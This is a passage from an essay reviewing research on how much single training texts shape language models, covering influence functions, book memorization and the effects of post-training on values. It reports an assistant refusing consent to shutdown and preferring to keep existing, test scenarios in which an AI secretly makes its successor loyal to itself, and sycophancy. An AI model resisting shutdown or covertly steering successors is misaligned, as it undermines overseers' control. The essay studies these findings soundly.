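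The influence formula assumes that training has finished at a single lowest point and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Dagli and colleagues point out that deep learning violates both assumptions. In a 2020 paper, Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi showed that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that they depended on details of the network's design and training.

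Removing a novel poses another problem because it means removing many training examples at once. *The Lost Night* would fill about 15 examples of 8,192 tokens each. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain that the usual formula can be inaccurate for a group, since removing many examples may shift the parameters too far for a straight-line approximation. They developed a correction that improved the estimates for linear models. Fifteen examples among billions is a tiny group, so this may matter less for one novel than for a whole library.

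Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022) asked what influence functions estimate when they fail to match retraining. They found that in neural networks the formula closely approximates the result of training the finished model a little further with less weight on one example, while penalising it for moving far from its current parameters and predictions. An influence score for a book therefore concerns how the existing model would change if the book were given less weight. The objection depends instead on the removal difference, which concerns the model that would have existed without the book, and an influence score near zero is weak evidence about that.

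Methods for identifying influential training passages can give very different results. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia summaries and had it write sentences. They used several methods to look for the training passage that most influenced each sentence. They then gave the model one extra training step on that passage and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. Passages picked at random changed it by 1.6% on average, and those picked by TrackStar changed it by 3.9%. Passages picked by BM25, an old search method that matches words, changed it by 159%.

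Word matching lost much of its advantage with a model trained on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. Its picks changed the probability by 76%, against 43% for random passages and 98% for the researchers' own method. The researchers also tested removal directly for four generated sentences by retraining the model without each method's top-ranked passages. Loss rose most when they removed their own method's picks. The study does not establish which method is best, because the researchers had an interest in that result, their models were tiny, and they ran TrackStar without one of its adjustments, but it gives reason to doubt a single method's list of influential texts.

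Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, measured the disagreement by comparing 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods were of four types, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning, or shared words. Methods of different types mostly ranked the same documents very differently, and the rankings from gradients and from similarity of meaning had almost no correlation. One method's scores sometimes helped predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, but across types the accuracy seldom exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covered fine-tuning and did not test which methods were right, so one of them could still be accurate for pretraining.

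Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want, even after other methods had given negative results. In a dispute over whether a novelist should have a say in a model's values, she could present the method that ranks her book highest and the company could present one that ranks it near the bottom, with both quoting their figures accurately. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on a method, and on a retraining test to check it, before either saw any scores.

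A novelist trying to measure her work's effect on a model would be at a disadvantage to the company that trained it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that people who supply data usually lack access to the commercial model and its training details. The researchers tested stand-in models that an outsider could train, which gave useful estimates when they came from the same design family as the original but failed when the design was different. Even the successful cases assumed that the outsider had the full training data. The novelist would need the company's cooperation to get that data, while the company would be disputing her claim.

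## How evenly influence is spread across works

According to the scaling laws, removing one average novel would raise a model's average loss by about 2 in 10 billion. But a few works, such as the only manual on repairing harmoniums, could greatly affect a few answers.

One way to measure how concentrated influence is is to rank documents by their influence on an answer and find what share of the total the top 1% account for. Suppose 1,000 documents have a combined influence of 1,000 units. If each has one unit, any ten account for 1% of the total. If ten documents have 40 units each and the other 990 share the remaining 600, the top ten account for 40%. The average is one unit per document in both cases.

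A document with a high share of the total influence on an answer may still be unimportant, because that total may be tiny. It therefore also matters how much the top documents change the answer. Both numbers vary from answer to answer, because each answer has its own ranking of documents.

### Influence on a chatbot's answers

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They were the first to apply influence functions, which estimate a text's effect without retraining, to models this large. They collected answers from an AI assistant and simple sentences, such as one naming the first US president, then scored millions of 512-token passages of pretraining text for their influence on each answer or sentence.

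In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. An even spread would give them 1%. But in a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages, so even if they hold 52% of the influence, each has on average about 0.001% of the total. The researchers found no ordinary answer that a single passage dominated. They warned that the measure is crude because it ignores passages that made an answer less likely, and they suspect it understates the concentration.

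The influence scores decreased gradually from the highest, with a long tail in which extreme values are rare but can be very large. The team could search only a fraction of the training data, so it probably missed some of the most influential passages.

A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers the researchers plotted had a passage above 1. When a user asked whether an AI should accept a little harm in exchange for a lot of helpfulness, the assistant answered that this was a terrible idea. For the largest model, a passage about keeping a cleaning robot from damaging the floor scored 0.126 on this answer, so another copy would raise the answer's probability by about 13%.

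The answer was about 100 words long, so this is roughly 0.001 per token, about five million times the estimated effect of a whole novel on average loss. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different models and methods. Still, a passage of a few hundred words can apparently have a noticeable effect on one answer while barely changing the average loss.

Larger models seem to be influenced more by passages on related subjects than by passages that share words with an answer. For the same question about harm and helpfulness, an influential passage for the smallest model was a complaint about internet parody that happened to contain the phrase "race to the bottom", which the assistant had also used. It scored 0.681, enough to almost double the answer's probability. For another answer, a plan for making paperclips, an influential passage for the smallest model was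 the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The top passages for the largest model shared few words with the answers but dealt with related subjects. The researchers also printed lower scores for the largest model in these cases, which suggests that influence becomes more widely shared as models grow, though a few examples can't establish that.

### The answer about being shut down

In another exchange, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another about a coalition crisis in Israel. These two passages shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

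For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The crew of a spaceship is about to leave behind its computer, Hal, which is sorry that they cannot stay and asks why. The second passage was about a man dying of thirst in the desert who meets a snake. Most of the other influential passages were science fiction about machines that behave like people and often want to survive. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating such stories at an abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences in the training data.

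Out of millions of passages, a scene with the computer Hal from Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* ranked as the most influential on a model's answer about whether an AI should accept being switched off. This is one of the best examples creators could cite, but the ranking does not show that the model would have answered differently without Clarke. Many other passages influenced the answer in the same direction, and Hal is famous enough to appear in many texts by other writers.

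The study also covered only pretraining, and the assistant that gave the answer was larger than any of the four models. The scores therefore concern how a model became able to give such an answer, while post-training may explain why the assistant gave it.

The method is also open to doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. One reason they gave is that changes in a model's parameters do not reliably correspond to changes in its behaviour. Retraining large models was too expensive, so Grosse's team had checked their estimates against a calculation of how the finished model would respond to a reweighted text.

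### Facts, reasoning and style

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how pretraining documents influence a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the world's tallest mountain, and a mathematical one for the slope of a line through two points. The researchers gave 40 questions of each kind to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on the answers.

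Single documents usually mattered more to the factual answers than to the mathematical ones, after an adjustment for how much information each answer contained. At least one of the 500 most influential documents stated the answer for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger.

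The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often worked through the same procedure with different numbers. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. Someone who wrote a clear explanation of slopes may therefore have slightly affected thousands of answers, while someone who wrote a page about a little-known library may have affected a single answer more strongly.

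In an example from Ruis and colleagues' study, the top 5% of documents held 20% of the positive influence. For the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share for mathematics than for facts, even though each of them usually had less influence in absolute terms. The researchers think noise may explain the bigger share, because a page of lunar eclipse dates ranked first for one of the slope questions.

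The two models had trained on the same data, but their influence scores for the same questions had an average correlation of only 0.02. If those scores are accurate, a text that strongly influences one model may hardly influence another trained on the same text. An author whose say depended on her influence would have to establish that influence again for every new model.

Even with a simple fact, the text that states it may not be the text that influences a model's answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested 5,415 facts on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced the TrackStar method. They gave the finished model one extra training step on a sentence and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, and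 the sentences that TrackStar ranked highest raised it by 0.90%.

The team then searched all 365 million passages the model had trained on. For about half of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the answer. Many of the other passages mentioned only one of the names involved. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a California professor also named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from an Ethiopian first name. If so, the professor's biographer influenced an answer about a man the biography never mentioned.

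TrackStar had an advantage in this test because it selects passages by their gradients, which a training step also uses. Berdoz and colleagues got the opposite result in their experiment on tiny models, where word matching did far better than TrackStar. Chang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, because the influential passages more often stated the fact. An encyclopaedist's claim to have influenced an answer may therefore be stronger for a large model than for a small one.

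Novelists are more likely to contribute style than facts, and Berdoz and colleagues found signs that models draw style from many passages. In their model trained on literary texts, an extra training step on the passage their method ranked first changed the probability of a generated sentence by 98%, while a step on the top 20 passages changed it by 471%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, the change fell from 134% with one passage to 77% with 20, which suggests that one passage had supplied most of the relevant information. Random passages also had large effects on the literary model, which had trained on only 2 million tokens, so the exact percentages would not apply to a commercial model.

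### Evidence from retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided influence functions by training thousands of models. They trained 2,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a random 70% of the training pictures for each. Each picture was left out of training for about 600 of the models, so they could compare models trained with it and without it.

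One study looked for training pictures that each raised a model's chance of correctly classifying a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. It found at least one such training picture for 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set, and exactly one for 1,298 of those.

The pictures in a pair usually resembled each other in some unusual way. Feldman had earlier proposed an explanation. Most categories contain many rare varieties, and a model can learn a rare variety only from the few examples it gets. If a single training picture shows a bus from directly above, the model may need that picture to recognise other buses from above, while removing any one of a thousand ordinary bus pictures would have no effect. The same reasoning would apply to the harmonium manual. However, these models were image classifiers, far smaller than today's language models. Language models train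 on so much text that a subject covered by only one document must be very obscure.

Coalson and colleagues found influence harder to trace when they looked for the training documents that led a small language model to produce toxic language. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33% and made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

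Scoring whole documents was part of the problem, because the scores mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson's team picked out short clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, and trained new models away from them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Influence can therefore be concentrated in a small fraction of the words in a training set, even when those words come from a very large number of authors.

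### Books that models can recite

Memorization is the extreme case of a text influencing a model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured it for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies have used for training. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end of the book.

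To reproduce 50 tokens half the time, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 met that standard for 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. If the standard is one success in a hundred attempts, the figure rises to 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the figure stayed below 0.4% with every model.

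The table shows the share of each novel that three models would reproduce at least half the time. All three were trained on Books3, and Pythia is an open research model.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 43.26% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.08% | 0.26% |

The researchers then recovered almost all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 by supplying only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and letting the model continue, with a small adjustment at the ends of chapters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering four whole books, nearly word for word, from a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

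Most books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. Even when one success in a thousand attempts was enough to count, Llama 3.1 could reproduce less than 2% of most of the 200 books, and the team estimated that it had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 as a whole. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, had expected something like 1% or 2% for every book, and he told the newsletter Understanding AI that the variation surprised him (*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, 2025). The study's figure for that book is now 43%.

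A model can retain much of a book even when the measured figure is low. Llama 3.1 could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The researchers also found that it had memorized most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, although Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book.

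### Duplication and fame

Repetition explains much of the difference between books. A model may train only a few times on a sentence that appears in one novel, but thousands of times on a famous sentence that readers quote in reviews, essays and social media posts. Seven large models from several companies had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that both passages contain lines widely copied online.

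Some of what looks like a model's memory of a book may come from other texts that contain the same passages. Researchers tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The model could still reproduce short pieces of Coates's book, but only where Coates had quoted something famous, such as the King James Bible or a speech by Barack Obama.

Fame can make any single copy of a text less important. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced their largest model's ability to complete the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The top 100 all contained nearly the same words. The highest-ranked passage was a review of a different novel, *The Dinner*, which quotes the sentence. Its score was 0.009, so another copy would have made the correct completion less than 1% more probable. A text containing the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 for that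 speech, so repetition does not always have this effect. But researchers would have to remove every quotation of Tolstoy, as well as the novel, to measure his influence on a model.

Memorization depends on the model as well as on repetition. Llama 3.1 could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. A company can reduce memorization by deleting duplicates from its training data, so how much of an author's text a model memorizes depends partly on engineering choices that have nothing to do with her.

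### What a model knows about a book

Reciting a book is a much higher standard than knowing something about it. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether commercial models met the lower standard for 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They gave the models short passages with a character's name removed and asked for the missing name. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, the answer was Grover.

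Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because books in a pirate collection may differ from other books in ways that also affect a model's score. Jia and Nagaraj instead used publication year, which strongly affected whether a book was included because the pirate library behind Books3 had been much more active in some years than in others. If publication year affects a model's accuracy only through inclusion in Books3, it can be used to isolate the effect of inclusion. That condition is hard to verify, since people online may also discuss books from some years more than others.

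Inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. It had no detectable effect on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the companies had not disclosed whether they used Books3, so the researchers inferred this from the results. They concluded that they could refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on a model's performance.

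In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor who specialises in copyright, objected to the word "performance". He pointed out that other researchers had already used the missing-name test to detect memorization, and argued that a model's ability to supply "Grover" is almost no evidence of how well it can translate, summarise or follow instructions. He accepted that Books3 had measurably affected what the models could recall, and objected only to treating this as evidence that the books made the models more useful.

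Sag is right about usefulness, and his point limits what authors can conclude from the study. But the objection to their having a say rests on a broader claim, that removing one author's work would barely change the model. A model that can no longer name the characters in that author's book has changed in at least one respect. *Cloze Encounters* is evidence that such changes are common, but it reports an average over thousands of books, which shows little about how much any particular book mattered.

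Jia and Nagaraj also found that inclusion mattered more for less popular books. This is compatible with the finding that models memorize the most famous books, because the two results measure different things. A model that had never trained on *Harry Potter* could learn the characters' names from reviews, fan sites and film summaries, so adding the novel might raise the model's score on it from 90% to 92%. Adding an obscure thriller might raise the score for that book from 5% to 10%. The model would still score far higher on *Harry Potter*, but its score on the thriller would depend more on the thriller's author.

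### Where the factual premise holds

The objection's third premise is that the removal difference is negligible for any one creator. This is false if every behaviour counts. Removing *Harry Potter* and everything that quotes it would leave Llama 3.1 unable to recite the book, and removing an obscure thriller would probably make a model worse at answering questions about that thriller. Someone who wrote the only text on a rare subject may also affect every answer about it, if language models resemble the image classifiers in this respect.

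The work of practically any one author, even a famous one, barely changes a model's general performance. J. K. Rowling's first novel is no longer than many others and makes up a similarly tiny part of the training data. Individual authors also seem to have little effect on mathematical reasoning and literary style, where influence comes from many texts. For facts, an author's influence depends on how many other people have written down the same thing, and an author who is the only source for a fact may noticeably affect the model's answer.

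An objector can therefore narrow the premise and claim that nearly every creator's work makes a negligible difference to the behaviours that a say would cover. Those behaviours include how a chatbot advises the daughter of a man with dementia, which more people want a part in deciding than whether it can name the characters in their novels. A model has trained on an enormous number of memoirs, advice columns, medical leaflets and forum posts about dementia care. Judging from the studies of reasoning and style, no single one of these is likely to matter much, and *The Lost Night*, a thriller, should matter even less. A single author is more likely to affect a model's values on a question that few people have written about, as may once have been true of whether a machine should let people switch it off.

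## How much single works shape a model's values

The studies of mathematics and style measured only how well a model predicts text or answers questions with a right answer, not its values. No company has published a comparison of the advice a large model gives when trained with and without a particular book, so the evidence on values comes mainly from studies of smaller models and large groups of texts.

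### Animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia

The closest thing to a test of single works is a study of short additions to Wikipedia. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They have made 125 edits on 115 pages. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) looked for the influence of these edits on language models in three ways.

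They began with TrackStar, which ranks texts by comparing gradients. They took 36 sections on animal welfare from the edited articles and paired each with a section on something else from the same article, such as the company's history. They also wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. They then used TrackStar with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to rank all 72 sections for each question. Welfare sections took 68% of the top-five places on the welfare questions and about 52% on the other questions, close to the 50% expected by chance.

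The second test used MAGIC, which estimates the effect of removing a document by working backwards through a training run. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 236 documents, half of them welfare edits and half unrelated Wikipedia passages. They repeated this for a total of five runs, shuffling the documents differently each time. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare questions were all edits. On the other questions, only four to six of the top ten were edits.

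The edits that ranked highly in several runs contained concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. Brief statements of a politician's position tended to rank low. This fits the earlier evidence that an author matters most as a source of specific facts, which most novelists don't supply.

For the third test, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the unrelated passages. They compared the copies by perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with loss. On the welfare text, the copy trained on the edits scored 32% lower than the other copy (8.4 against 12.4). The original model scored 11.9. The researchers call the welfare text "held-out" in the abstract, but according to the methods section, they tested both copies on the same two sets of text they had used for training. Models normally get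 better at predicting text they have just trained on, so this result adds little evidence.

### One edit among trillions of tokens

All three tests concern prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot tells people. A model could get better at predicting sentences about battery cages without giving hens' welfare more weight in its advice. The second test also compared the edits only with unrelated text. An egg producer's press release about its cages might have ranked just as highly, even though it would be unlikely to push the model towards the volunteers' values.

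The TrackStar result does not establish that Llama 3.1 trained on the edits. The researchers chose the 72 sections themselves, and the paper gives no dates for the edits, so some may be newer than the model. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. They disclose that they work with animal welfare organisations, one researcher belongs to the group whose edits they studied, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI.

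The largest gap is between 236 documents and a commercial training set. The researchers argue that training a commercial model would dilute the influence they measured by a factor of only two to five. They base this on a ninefold boost for Wikipedia, which developers weight more heavily and train on several times, and on their own small starting model, which they say had already trained on about a trillion tokens. But the influence they measured came from fine-tuning on the 236 documents, each of which was 0.4% of the total. If the documents averaged 500 tokens, the whole set held 118,000 tokens, and a training set of 15 trillion is about 127 million times larger. Even with the ninefold boost, the dilution would be about 14 million. Fine-tuning and pretraining differ too much for that figure to be precise, but the true dilution is probably far greater than fivefold.

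The researchers add that news reports and press releases repeat many of the same facts, so the edits belong to a cluster of texts that all influence a model in the same direction. This makes it more plausible that the cluster has an effect, but it also makes any one edit matter less, because a model trained without that edit would still learn about a supermarket's broken promise from the news.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that text about animal welfare mostly affects how a model handles animal welfare, not other topics about the same companies. It cannot show how much one edit changes a commercial model, or whether the edit changes the model's values at all.

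### Training models on stories about AI

To test how pretraining text affects a model's behavior, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow its developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own aims. The researchers called choices like the second misaligned.

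The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training. The researchers generated the extra documents to match the situations in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
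| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that pretraining text can change which actions a model favours. For the answer about being shut down, a scene with the computer Hal ranked as the most influential passage, and this evidence makes that ranking look less like an accident of the method. The filter that removed text about AI was designed to catch fictional machines such as Hal, and the model trained without that text made fewer misaligned choices.

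But these effects come from enormous groups of texts. The extra documents, which other AI models wrote, came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the length of some 46,000 novels. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens, the length of nearly 390,000 novels, and the misalignment rate on the matched questions fell by 14 percentage points. Divided equally, that fall is about 0.00004 of a point for each novel's length of text. Some works have more influence than others, and Arthur C. Clarke's surely had more than most, but a novel would need almost 3,000 times the average influence to move the rate by a tenth of a point.

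The experiment has other limits. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat it with different random seeds, and a choice between two written options is a crude test of how a model would act. The researchers also leave open whether the same amount of text would have the same effect in a much larger training set. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small, nearly constant number of documents can be enough to teach a model some narrow behaviours, whatever the model's size. Nobody has shown that this holds for broad values, or for books written for ordinary readers.

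### How much survives post-training

People use models that have been through post-training, which could erase what an author contributed earlier. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one pretrained on ordinary text picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one pretrained on extra stories of well-behaved AIs picked it 9% of the time. The difference might have been smaller if the post-training had dealt with the same risks, but its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing a model.

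The model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AIs did worst of the four on the matched questions before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a novel about a murderous computer could make a model behave worse before post-training and better after it.

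An author's influence also depends on when the company uses her work. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and made copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy ended on educational web text and another on safety text, in which harmful requests came with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical training on example answers, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained both to favour answers that another AI model had rated highly. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24. The safety text had affected the model in a way that tests between these two rounds of training did not detect.

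When the researchers put filtered web text after the safety text, most of the protection disappeared. Authors have no control over the order, because the company decides whether a book comes first or last.

The protection also shrank as the earlier training grew. On a slightly wider set of test prompts, it was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text equalled about 1% of the earlier training data. It fell to 3.0 points at about 0.1%, with a large margin of error, and to about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, when the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. This strongly supports the objection, because text as long as 4,000 novels, written about the behaviour being tested and placed where it would count most, had almost no measurable effect on a small model with a long training history. But the experiment measured only refusals, so the result may not carry over to every value.

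Training effects were less stable in experiments on compassion for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked AI with concern for animals, and another on conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare and the second 40%, though the comparison was uneven because the first had seen 27 times as much relevant text. After 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects, both scored about 52%.

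The choice of later examples matters as well as their number. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model that had already trained on documents about compassion scored 60% on a version of the same test. After fine-tuning on general helpfulness examples it scored 36%, and after fine-tuning on programming examples it scored 65%, which was not a significant change. The exact scores are uncertain because they are based on answers to only 30 questions, graded by another AI model. But whether the documents' influence lasted seems to have depended on which dataset an engineer used next.

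### The values that post-training adds

Post-training can set a model's opinions very quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Another model judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. The study compared two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, with mostly neutral answers on such topics. Alpaca contains artificial examples, which lean towards support.

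The models soon took on the stances in their training examples. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, and that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The people who assembled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so they shaped the models' stances on immigration more or less by accident.

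The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the models' stances little. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two widely used datasets, the paired answers differed mostly in style and length, and seldom in the values they expressed. When the researchers had another AI model write pairs that expressed different values, one common training method shifted the models' stances strongly. They did not study pretraining, so their results do not show how much of a model's outlook comes from authors.

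Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in commercial models. Researchers took two Gemini models straight from pretraining and trained them only on example answers. On most safety tests, these versions behaved much like the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team attributes the behaviour to pretraining and example answers combined, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

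The balance of opinion among the examples matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers built training sets from survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree, and varied the share of answers that matched each side. They did the same for groups that differed in education and religion. When the trained models answered without reasoning first, their answers leaned further towards the majority than the training examples did. People whose views are in the minority among the examples may therefore have less than proportionate influence.

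Liu and colleagues could remove a model's political lean with a second round of training on balanced example answers. Other methods left more of the lean in place. But they had introduced the lean themselves through earlier fine-tuning, so the result does not prove that a company could as easily remove a tendency from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

### Tracing unsafe behaviour to training examples

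If an unsafe tendency came from a few bad examples, researchers could find those examples and hold their writers responsible. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, searched a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples for those whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20%, or almost 188,000. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into unsafe answers, and the success rate of one kind of attack fell by up to 22%.

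Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as arithmetic word problems, simple programming tasks and records of software tools that had failed to run. Someone who wrote one of those word problems may have made a model slightly less safe, and nobody could tell by reading it. But the result concerns a very large group of examples and doesn't measure what any single one contributed.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing the examples that visibly show a bad trait often fails to remove the trait. The team studied three traits that its Gemini models pick up from example answers, including negative emotion and confusion about the date. The failures suggest that reading a text is a poor way to tell whether its author contributed to a particular trait. A novelist may recognise her own outlook in a chatbot's advice that her work did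 not influence, and the advice may have been shaped by a writer whose work it does not visibly resemble.

### Does post-training create values or select them?

An objector could use this evidence to argue that if post-training determines a model's values, authors contribute even less to them than to its knowledge and style. On a rival view, post-training mostly selects among tendencies the model has already learned from authors.

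Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the rival view for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. According to the paper, these characters are based on real people and fictional characters in the training data. On this account, a patient, tactful assistant is possible because the pretraining text contains many patient, tactful people, including some invented by novelists.

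Some measurements of models' internal activity support this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from seven families represented five kinds of moral concern separately after pretraining, before anyone had trained them to be assistants. Post-training strengthened or weakened these representations but did not introduce them. However, a model can represent a moral concern without acting on it. For example, it needs some grasp of cruelty both to write a convincing villain and to comfort a victim.

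Evidence about reward models, the scoring systems used in post-training, bears more directly on values. Reward models are language models that companies have trained further on choices between answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma by having them score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same choices.

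The researchers found the same difference in the underlying models straight after pretraining. They then trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether more comparisons would remove it. The gap between Llama and Gemma became small only after about 100,000 comparisons. With a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained even then. Pretraining text can affect values twice, first by shaping the model and then by shaping the reward model that scores its answers.

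*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points the other way. It examined which moral and factual questions a model gives way on when a user disagrees. Models with the same pretraining but different post-training gave way on different questions. A model's own post-training predicted this pattern best, and its pretrained version predicted it worst. For some models that skipped training on example answers, though, the pretrained version could predict much of the pattern.

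These findings are compatible if pretraining supplies a broad range of tendencies and post-training determines how strongly, and on which questions, a model shows them. That seems the most likely reading. If it is right, the objector cannot dismiss authors as a group by saying that values come only from post-training. But it gives little support to any one author's claim to a say. If a model learned tact from millions of conversations in novels, letters and forum posts, post-training could draw on much the same tact whether or not Bartz had written *The Lost Night*.

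### Influence per person

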